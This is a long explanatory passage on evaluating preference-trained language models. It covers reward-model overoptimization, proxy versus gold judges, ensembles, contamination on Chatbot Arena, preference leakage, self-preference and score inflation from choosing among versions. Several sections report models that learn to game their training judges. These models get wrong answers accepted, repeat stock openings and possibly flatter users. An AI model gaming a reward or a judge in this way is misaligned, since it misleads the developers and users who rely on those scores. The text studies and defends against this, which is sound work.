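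Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalizing the model for moving away from that point worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

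The curves reflect two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, so choosing high scores selects partly for luck. This noise slows the rise in gold reward but doesn't cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a second kind of error, which arises on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra words have stopped helping. In a head-to-head test, noise exaggerates a real lead, but the second kind of error can make the worse model appear to win.

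More recent judges show the same pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 held-out prompts. When the training judge gave a verdict without reasoning first, the gold judge's scores fell as the training judge's scores rose.

### Overoptimization in DPO

Overoptimization also appears in DPO, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different penalties to the same margin. For each method they tried seven values of β, the setting that controls how close the model stays to its reference. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those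 in the data set on separate evaluation prompts.

As the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With the loosest settings, most models did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

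Correcting for length during training did not remove the fault, so an evaluator can't rely on a length-controlled win rate to expose it. A model trained with DPO can learn any accidental difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and a reward model trained on the same pairs is likely to learn many of the same differences. The two can share errors even if the developer never used that reward model in training.

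### How much improvement the data can support

A result from September 2026 relates the possible improvement to the number of recorded comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove it for a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. If the preference data contain M comparisons and the trained model stays within a KL divergence of K from the starting model, then

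gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum comes from a separate limit. The starting model chooses answers independently of their quality, and a change of size K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of other answers, so training can at most find the best of those 2pM. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

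Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this ceiling by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair and choosing the highest-ranked relevant one within the KL limit. For large M, the result is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. Ignoring constants, the gain therefore grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

To test the effect of data size, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Arena prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, a language model wrote 8,192 answers, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. The table shows how well four growth rules fitted the results for the smallest proxy. R² is the share of the variation that a rule accounts for.

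| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The top two rules fit almost equally well here, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels for this proxy were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better. Both rules imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

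The experiment used no human preferences and did not train a language model on the proxies. It also located each peak with the gold model, which a developer who has only a proxy can't do. The theorem sets a ceiling but doesn't predict a fall beyond it. It does help explain why new test prompts don't solve the problem, since M is the number of comparisons used in training. A judge that learned from the same M comparisons has no further evidence about which answers are better, however many prompts it judges.

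### A rising score and a falling one

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment on a short-story writing task, using judges that write out their verdicts. "Thinking" judges reason before choosing between two answers, and "Answer-Only" judges choose immediately.

Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the preferred story was the one with more votes. On 1,000 further pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then labeled other pairs of stories, which the researchers used to train the proxy judges. During online DPO, the language model kept writing new pairs of stories and a proxy chose between them. Every ten steps, the proxy and the gold judge each compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned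 each judge's verdicts into a separate set of ratings.

In one run, both the language model and its Thinking judge had 4 billion parameters. The two ratings moved in opposite directions late in training:

| Judge | Rating at step 320 | Rating at step 460 | Implied win rate of the later version over the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy used in training | 1808 | 1971 | 72% |
| Gold | 803 | 501 | 15% |

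Ratings from different judges are on different scales, so 1971 and 501 can't be compared directly, but the changes within each row can, since a 400-point difference stands for odds of ten to one. The story prompts in this test were deliberately kept out of the language model's training. An evaluator with those prompts and only the proxy would still have replaced the earlier version with the later one, even though the gold judge clearly preferred the earlier one.

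The size of the fall is uncertain. Step 320 had the run's highest gold rating, probably partly by luck, and the rating was still 577 ten steps before the end. Raychev and colleagues stress that the gold judge is itself a learned model. Its 79% agreement was measured on stories by people, and it may be less reliable on stories by a model after long training. The gold judge and the proxies share 1,000 story pairs for validation, and the tests of the language model reuse the prompts from those pairs. All the models are from the Qwen3 family. The experiment therefore shows that the proxy and the gold judge came to disagree, but not that human readers liked the later stories less.

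The gold judge also missed some problems. In another run, with an Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the gold rating was at its peak. A reader who saw only one of these stories would have no reason to object, but a regular user would soon notice the repetition.

Thinking judges matched the gold labels on stored pairs more often than Answer-Only judges of the same size, but in seven of eight comparisons the Answer-Only judge produced the language model with the higher peak gold rating. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Frick and colleagues' finding that accuracy on single votes predicted which reward models would train better language models. They trained once on a fixed set of pairs, whereas online DPO keeps producing new answers that the judge never saw in training. A different Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs and preferred the models trained by Answer-Only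 judges in 42, which is inconclusive.

### A judge from outside the training

The obvious remedy is to test with a judge that had no part in training, and splitting the preference data is an easy way to get one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training a separate reward model on each half of the comparisons, then using one to train language models and the other to test them. It reports that the two scores agreed early in training, but that the test model's score was lower later on. Continued agreement would not have proved that the improvement was real, because both reward models might fail in the same way.

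Even the random seed used in pretraining affects how independent two judges are. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models from other copies scored its picks clearly lower than reward models from the same copy did. A judge built on the same pretrained model as a reward model is therefore likely to miss some of that reward model's errors, even if its final training was different.

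An independent judge should have a different base model and be trained on different votes, and the developer should not have used it to choose among versions. It should also be unrelated to the models under test, to avoid preference leakage, a bias in which a judge favors models trained on its own output or that of a related model. If a user profile guided the training, a judge that reads the same profile isn't independent either.

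In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) called a model "hacked" if it improved according to the reward model that had supplied its training labels but got worse according to GPT-4. This rule is useful when the two judges disagree, but when both rate the model as improved, they may share the same error.

Zhou found that after a model was trained against a Qwen judge, its wrong answers also more often fooled judges not used in training. Gemma's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama's from 48% to 57%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a more mixed result, in which errors learned against two judges partly fooled a judge from another family, while errors learned against a third hardly fooled it. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with reasoning judges could earn high scores from the gold judge and on a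 public benchmark without giving better answers.

Zhou's most effective fix was to make the judge commit to its own solution before assessing the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1%. The method suits math, where a judge can check whether two answers match, but it helps much less with a wedding toast, since a good toast can differ completely from the one the judge would have written.

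### Several judges at once

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score every answer together. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

mean score = average of the five scores

worst-case score = lowest of the five scores

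uncertainty-weighted score = average − λ × variance of the five scores

Suppose four models score an answer at 1 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6. The mean is 2, so averaging ranks this answer above one that all five models score at 1.5. Its worst-case score is 1, and its variance is 4, so its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 0. The other answer wins under both of these cautious rules because it scores 1.5 on each.

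In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the cautious rules, even when they reversed a quarter of the preference labels. Selecting by the mean did lead to overoptimization with those noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on distance from the starting model to avoid overoptimization. In all these tests, a learned gold model again stood in for the true preference.

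Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. Using human preference data for summaries and chat, they found that ensembles beat single reward models, and worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. But no way of combining the members' scores can correct an error they all make. Even with ensembles, their summarization models became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy, and their chat models overused stock formats.

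Zhou tested a stricter ensemble, which accepted an answer only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. It still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 44% before training. An evaluator can use disagreement within an ensemble to find answers that need human review, but unanimous approval is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of judges. If the developer used the ensemble in training, the evaluator also needs a judge from outside it.

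### Fresh votes on the finished models

With either remedy, people still have to vote on answers from the finished models, because older votes can't show how users react to habits a model picked up later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends having people compare versions saved at different points in training. In the paper's own test of this kind, the models improved, but people's ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

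A developer can also use new votes for further training. In the same study, people preferred a model trained on a mix of old and new comparisons to one trained on the same number of comparisons, all old. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, retraining the reward model in k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold reward if the constants stay the same and the distances from each round can be added together. They did not test those assumptions. Once the developer has trained on the new votes, they are part of the shared data, so the next test needs fresh votes.

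The clearest sign of overoptimization is a score that keeps rising with the training judge while users' preference falls. In this invented example, each figure is the win rate of a saved version against the model before preference training:

| Training completed | Training judge | Independent judge | Fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 62% | 58% | 57% |
| 75% | 66% | 59% | 54% |
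| 100% | 69% | 58% | 50% |

The five-point gap between the training judge and the voters at the halfway mark isn't enough to show harm, because noise alone can inflate a score while the model is still improving. The reversal after that point is much stronger evidence. The independent judge's score levels off during this period, which is a useful warning, but that judge still gives the finished model a lead that doesn't appear in the users' votes.

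An evaluator who has only the finished models A and B can still use a sample of fresh votes to measure the judge's error rate separately on prompts where users preferred A and prompts where they preferred B. In the 60% example, the votes would split about evenly, and the judge's mistakes would be concentrated on the prompts where users preferred B. The evaluator could then use the two error rates to correct the judge's 60% to (60 − 30) / 60, or 50%. The correction is sensitive to errors in those rates. If a small sample gave an error rate of 25% instead of 30% on the prompts where users preferred B, the corrected figure would be about 54%, and A would seem to have a small lead.

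Fresh votes show where the judge fails to predict users' preferences, but not where users choose badly. If training has made A more flattering and people like being flattered, the judge and the voters will both prefer A. The evaluator can detect this problem only by measuring what happens to people who follow A's advice.

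## What must be held out besides the prompts

Fresh votes give a fair result only if neither model gained an advantage from overlap between its training and the test. Even if the test prompts were kept out of training, a model may have trained on nearly identical prompts, learned the habits of the people who will vote, or picked up its style from a model related to the judge. Its developer may also have chosen it from many versions because it happened to do well on this test.

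### Near-copies of prompts

New prompts on a live site can repeat earlier ones, because many people type the same thing. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena by Singh, Nan and colleagues, measured how often this happens. It examined 197,217 single-message conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, using prompts that Arena had sent to models from the company Cohere. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

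To find near-copies as well, they turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They counted two prompts as near-copies if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.95, where identical texts score 1. Including near-copies raised the overlap between December and January from 7.3% to 9%. Repeats within a single month were more common. Removing them cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

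Repeated prompts undermine a random split because copies can end up in both the training data and the test set. Suppose an evaluator randomly sets aside a fifth of the prompts for testing and trains a model on the rest. If two people asked the same question and one copy is in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training data. The evaluator should therefore group copies before splitting the data and put each group entirely in either the training data or the test set.

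Repeated prompts alone can't produce a large lead. Suppose 9% of the test prompts are repeats that only model A trained on, and A and B are otherwise equal. If A wins 75% of the time on the repeats, its overall win rate is about 52%. Even if it won on every repeat, it would reach only 54.5%.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that checks for overlapping text can detect some direct leaks but are much less useful for reworded prompts. A looser similarity threshold would find more reworded prompts but would also group questions that need different answers, such as two math problems that differ only in their numbers.

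Deleting every repeat from the test also makes it less representative of what users want. If a tenth of users ask for help with a cover letter, a test with only one such prompt gives that request too little weight. It is better to keep the repeats, mark which of them were in either model's training data, and report the win rate with and without the marked prompts.

### Overfitting or learning what people ask

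Training on Arena's data can help a model even if it has seen none of the test prompts, because it learns the kinds of things Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of training and varying only the share of the data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena's users.

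| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, did not improve. The researchers concluded that models can overfit to Arena, meaning they learn things that help only on Arena.

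The MMLU scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. This kind of training mostly changes how a model answers, and a multiple-choice test barely measures how well a model explains something. The copies trained on Arena data might also have given better answers to people who had never used Arena. Testing this would have required prompts and votes from a different group of users.

The choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge raises another doubt. Arena conversations contain answers from many companies' models. If the training data included answers from OpenAI's models, GPT-4o may have favored the copies that had learned to write like those models.

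LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts scored by an LLM judge, with no human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. The first version of the study's abstract described a relative gain of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", and the conference version names ArenaHard instead.

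LMArena also denies that such learning is a fault, and in a statement quoted by the news site The Decoder, it calls helping models to optimize for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". If a model learns that many people want help with code and gets better at coding, those people benefit. The disagreement is about whether Arena's visitors resemble the people who will use the model. Arena attracts many developers, and in one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most long documents.

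An evaluator can separate memorizing from useful learning by testing on three sets of prompts. Suppose a hospital compares model A, which trained on Arena data, with model B, which did not (the figures are invented):

| Test prompts | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|
| Arena prompts that A trained on | 70% |
| New Arena prompts | 58% |
| New prompts from the hospital's nurses | 50% |

The 12-point drop from the first row to the second suggests that A memorized some answers. The 58% is a real advantage for Arena's visitors, and A's developer could fairly report it that way. But the nurses don't benefit from it, so the hospital has no reason to prefer A.

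Some developers can learn more from Arena than others. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, so a company with more models on the site receives more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI, the two companies with the most data, had each received about a fifth of the total, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. This is partly because Arena shows leading models more often. Under its 2026 policy, Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models. An evaluator should therefore assume that a large developer has seen many recent Arena prompts.

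Any advantage a model gains from training on old prompts shrinks as users start to ask for other things. For example, the share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Testing both models on prompts written after they finished training shows whether what they learned is still useful.

For the same reason, the votes on both models should come from the same period. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, the second of which became more common over time. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D left the leaderboard before the second kind became common, B's rating still benefited from its early wins, and the models' ranking changed. Singh and colleagues also found that in spring 2025, 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, although Arena officially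 listed only 47 as retired. Arena now promises in its policy to publish a list of every model it has retired.

### Customers and raters

Splitting the data by user keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the held-out set, including ones that a search for similar text might miss. For example, a company that summarizes product reviews might send a model the same instructions thousands of times, each with a different review. Most of the text differs each time, but a model trained on a thousand of these requests has already learned how to handle the next one. Putting all of one customer's prompts on the same side of the split keeps such requests from appearing in both the training and held-out data.

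When OpenAI tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it held out customers and raters as well as prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the test prompts come from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. OpenAI's hired raters, whom it calls labelers, had written and ranked answers for training, so the models might have learned to please those particular people. OpenAI therefore also had the models compared by labelers who had produced no training data. Like the original labelers, they strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 baselines.

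A second experiment measured how well a reward model predicts the choices of new raters. OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group once. The models predicted the choices of their training labelers 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance with new raters. Most of what they had learned therefore applied to all the labelers.

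These results are reassuring about overfitting to individual raters, but they are weaker evidence about users' preferences. All the labelers were doing the same paid job for the same company, so new hires may share preferences with the training raters that customers don't have. The gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was also very large, and a small bias towards the training raters could matter much more when comparing two versions of one model.

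Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time with the raters who labeled A's training data, 59% with new raters from the same agency, and 54% with the product's users. The first drop suggests that A learned the habits of those particular raters. The second suggests that the agency's raters and the users have different preferences, which testing only with hired raters would not have revealed.

### The judge's relatives

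Preference leakage can arise when a large model judges a smaller one that was trained on the large model's answers. GPT-4o, for example, may reward habits that the smaller model copied from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The smaller models had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they had no earlier teacher model. Finally, the three large models judged the trained copies against one another on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

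The leakage score compares the verdicts of two judges on their two students:

leakage score = ½ × [(r₁ − m₁) / m₁ + (r₂ − m₂) / m₂]

Here r₁ is the first student's win rate according to its own teacher, and m₁ is the average of r₁ and the student's win rate according to the other judge. r₂ and m₂ are defined the same way for the second student.

Suppose the first student wins 60% of the time according to its teacher and 40% according to the other judge. Its average is 50%, and (60 − 50) / 50 is 20%. If there are no ties, the second student also gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other judge, so the leakage score is 20%. When the two students are about equal, the score is roughly the gap in percentage points between the win rates the two judges give a student.

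In one comparison, GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, but 36.8% of the time when Gemini was. The score was 18.4%. An evaluator who used only one of these judges would have picked that judge's own student.

The score doesn't show which judge is wrong. If people thought the students were equal, GPT-4o would be overrating its student by about 5 points and Gemini by about 13. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini had the strongest bias towards its students relative to the human majority vote, and Llama had the weakest.

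The bias also depends on which two judges the evaluator compares. These scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, include a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judges and teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
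| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no leakage, and on Arena-Hard, where Li and colleagues tested for significance, neither of this pair's scores differed clearly from zero. But a score near zero means only that the two judges agree about the two students. If GPT-4o and Llama favor the same kind of answer, they may both overrate a student of either one, and researchers couldn't detect this by swapping one judge for the other.

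#### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues then varied the link between the teacher and the judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relationship of the teacher to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A different model from the same series | 8.9% |
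| A different model from the same company's earlier series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a new student. The new student was not trained on the judge's own writing, yet the judge favored it almost as much. A developer may therefore train on a public data set without knowing that its text derives from the judge's output.

The low score in the last row is harder to interpret because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker models. If their verdicts were closer to guesses, the score would be low even with the same underlying bias.

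The training method also mattered. The score was 23.6% when students were trained to copy the teacher's answers and 5.2% when they were trained with DPO on the teacher's choices between other models' answers. It was −2.7% when students got no training and only saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt. Copying a judge's answers apparently passes on more of its preferences than one round of DPO on its choices. DPO is still risky, because longer training on a judge's choices can cause overoptimization.

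Mixing other data in with the teacher's answers reduced the bias in proportion to the amount added, but there was no safe threshold. Smaller students also tended to show more bias, perhaps because they learn a teacher's surface habits more easily than its knowledge. The bias was weakest on math questions and stronger on writing and programming, where judgments depend more on taste.

These surface habits explain part of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. A style correction would therefore reduce the bias but leave much of it in place.

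#### Correcting a related judge

If no unrelated judge is available, the evaluator can measure the bias with human votes and subtract it. Li and colleagues collected pairs in which people had voted and one answer came from a student of the GPT models, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured GPT-4's bias as

error bias = share of the student's losses that the judge calls wins − share of its wins that the judge calls losses

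In the earlier example of a 60% win between equal models, the error bias was 30% − 10%, or 20 points.

GPT-4's error bias was 17.8 points. Telling it to be impartial didn't help (18.3), nor did paraphrasing the text (18.7). Asking it to reason step by step before its verdict helped a little (15.6). Li and colleagues also tried calibration, which uses a separate set of human votes to estimate how much the judge favors the student and then shifts its verdicts the other way. Using the same shift for all prompts made the bias worse (20.7). Contextual calibration, which estimates the shift from similar examples, cut the bias to 7.3.

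With an error bias of 7.3 points, the judge would still score two equal models at about 54% to 46%. The final test must also exclude the votes used for calibration, or the evaluator will be checking the judge against the same votes used to correct it.

It is still unclear how much preference leakage distorts public leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on Arena with their ranks on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The difference is small and comes from only three models, and the two leaderboards differ in much more than their judges.

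### A judge's preference for its own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. An evaluator can easily avoid having GPT-4o judge GPT-4o. Preference leakage is harder to find because it concerns answers by another model, and developers rarely publish everything their models trained on.

The two biases may also work differently. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges recognize their own writing and prefer it. But judges asked to identify their own students' answers did no better than chance. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. So the students' answers contained clear traces of their teachers, and the judges favored those traces without being able to identify their source.

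A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies judges that read both images and text, identifies this ambiguity as a weakness of simply asking a model to compare its own text with another's. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and users pick them 65%, only the extra 5 points are evidence of self-preference.

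Another solution is to use questions with known answers, which make it possible to check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. If it picked its own wrong answer over a correct one, self-preference could explain the error. *Who Judges Matters* describes earlier work that uses such questions to separate harmful self-preference from real quality. In the paper's own experiment, no judge scores its own output, so only a possible bias towards other models from the same family remains.

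If models A and B come from two companies and the only good judges come from the same two, the evaluator can use one judge from each company and publish both results. If both judges rate A higher, the result is more convincing because the judge from B's company chose A despite any bias towards B. If each judge rates its own company's model higher, averaging the two verdicts cancels the biases only when they are equally strong, and Gemini's bias towards models trained on its outputs was stronger than GPT-4o's.

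Self-preference can also enter a model's training. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that developers now use LLM judges when they train reward models. A judge that prefers its own style can pass that preference to the reward model, which can pass it to a language model that never trained on the judge's writing.

### Which version to report

A developer can inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing the best result, even with new prompts, new raters and an unrelated judge. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in March 2025 by submitting Aya Vision 8B to Arena twice under different code names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

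LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the two scores' margins of error overlap. Both sides are right, since the 17-point difference between identical copies could only be noise, but a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one, 1069.

The more versions a developer tests, the luckier the best one is likely to be. For versions that are equally good, the expected inflation in rating points is roughly

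inflation = c × 347 / √(number of votes per version)

The fraction is the typical error in one version's rating when it plays evenly matched opponents. The factor c is how far the best of several random draws exceeds the average, measured in typical errors.

| Versions tested | c | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
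| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* became known for much larger figures. Its preprint reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Testing fewer versions can't produce a larger gain under the same assumptions, so at least one figure must be wrong. The preprint's appendix repeats the 50-point figure. The abstract and slides for the later conference version give neither figure, though the slides still include the test with identical copies.

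The larger figures come from assuming that the versions really differ in quality. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the result then depends entirely on how large a difference the researchers assume. It also argues that the simulation mixes real differences in quality with luck. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases one that users really like more, the leaderboard has helped the developer find a better model, and only the part of the score that came from luck is an error.

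Luck accounts for more of the best score's lead when the versions are similar. Suppose the true ratings of 20 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The best score will be about 39 points above the average, and about 36 of those points will be real. If the standard deviation is only 5 points and each version gets 1,000 votes, the best score will be about 23 points above the average, but only about 4 of those points will be real. The final candidates for a release are often close in quality, so a developer who picks the one with the best score may be choosing mostly on luck.

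The real part of the gain also matters if only some developers can get it. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena's main leaderboard between January and March 2025. They identified the companies by asking the models who had made them, so the counts are approximate. LMArena says that it lets every developer test as many versions as its system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more.

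#### Testing the chosen version again

Votes from new people remove the effect of luck in choosing a version. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena calls the score of any model it tested before release preliminary, however many versions there were, but it asks only for "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and the policy doesn't require them to publish how many versions they tried.

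The version that people voted on must be the version that users get. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Arena, but it wasn't the model that Meta released for download. Arena then said it would change its policies to avoid such confusion (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Under the current policy, a developer who wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score.

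A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 27 versions on Arena may be picking the one that best suits Arena's visitors, and that version will keep its advantage when more of them vote. Only votes from the people who will use the model show whether they like it too.

The same problem arises in private tests. Suppose a developer compares ten new versions of a model with the old one, using the same 400 prompts each time, and all eleven are equally good. On average, the highest-scoring new version will have a win rate of about 54% on those prompts, but its expected win rate on 400 new prompts is 50%. Once a developer has used a set of prompts to choose a version, those prompts are no longer held out, even if no model has trained on them. The developer needs one set of prompts for choosing a version and another for measuring the win rate it reports.

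### Four ways to split the data

Strict splits leave little data for testing. If 50 raters all judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and an evaluator holds out a fifth of the raters and a fifth of the prompts, only 4% of the judgments (2,000 of 50,000) involve both a new rater and a new prompt. Another 32% involve one but not the other, and the evaluator can use these to find out whether new raters or new prompts lower a model's win rate.

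A split by time doesn't require such a grid, because the evaluator can wait for new prompts and votes. Arena did this when it tested AutoEval on models released after AutoEval's training data ended.

| Split by | What to keep apart | Fault it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All copies and close variants of a prompt, and the prompts used to choose a version | Memorized answers; a version that was lucky on one set of prompts | Habits that win votes on any prompt |
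| User | The customers and raters behind the training data and those in the test | Repeated templates; answers tailored to particular raters | Tastes that all the hired raters share but users don't |
| Time | Training data and choice of version on one side, later prompts and votes on the other | Training on later data; outdated preferences; a lucky choice of version | Old questions that people keep asking |
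| Judge | The test judge and any model that wrote, labeled or selected the training data, including close relatives | Preference leakage; self-preference; overoptimization against the training judge | Errors that unrelated judges share |

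## How large a lead has to be

Even with a clean split, the test prompts are only a sample of what users might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies between samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores / √(number of prompts)

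In the earlier test, model A scored 1 on each of its 212 wins, 0 on its 148 losses and 0.5 on its 40 ties. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.468, so the standard error is 0.468 / 20, or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of A's 58%, from roughly 53% to 63%. This corresponds to a lead of about 24 to 89 rating points. The range is wide, but if the models were equal, a lead this large for either of them would occur in fewer than one test in 1,000.

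A common shortcut estimates the standard error of a win rate w on n prompts as √(w(1 − w) / n). It gives 2.5 points here because it treats every score as 0 or 1. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this shortcut for fractional scores too, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

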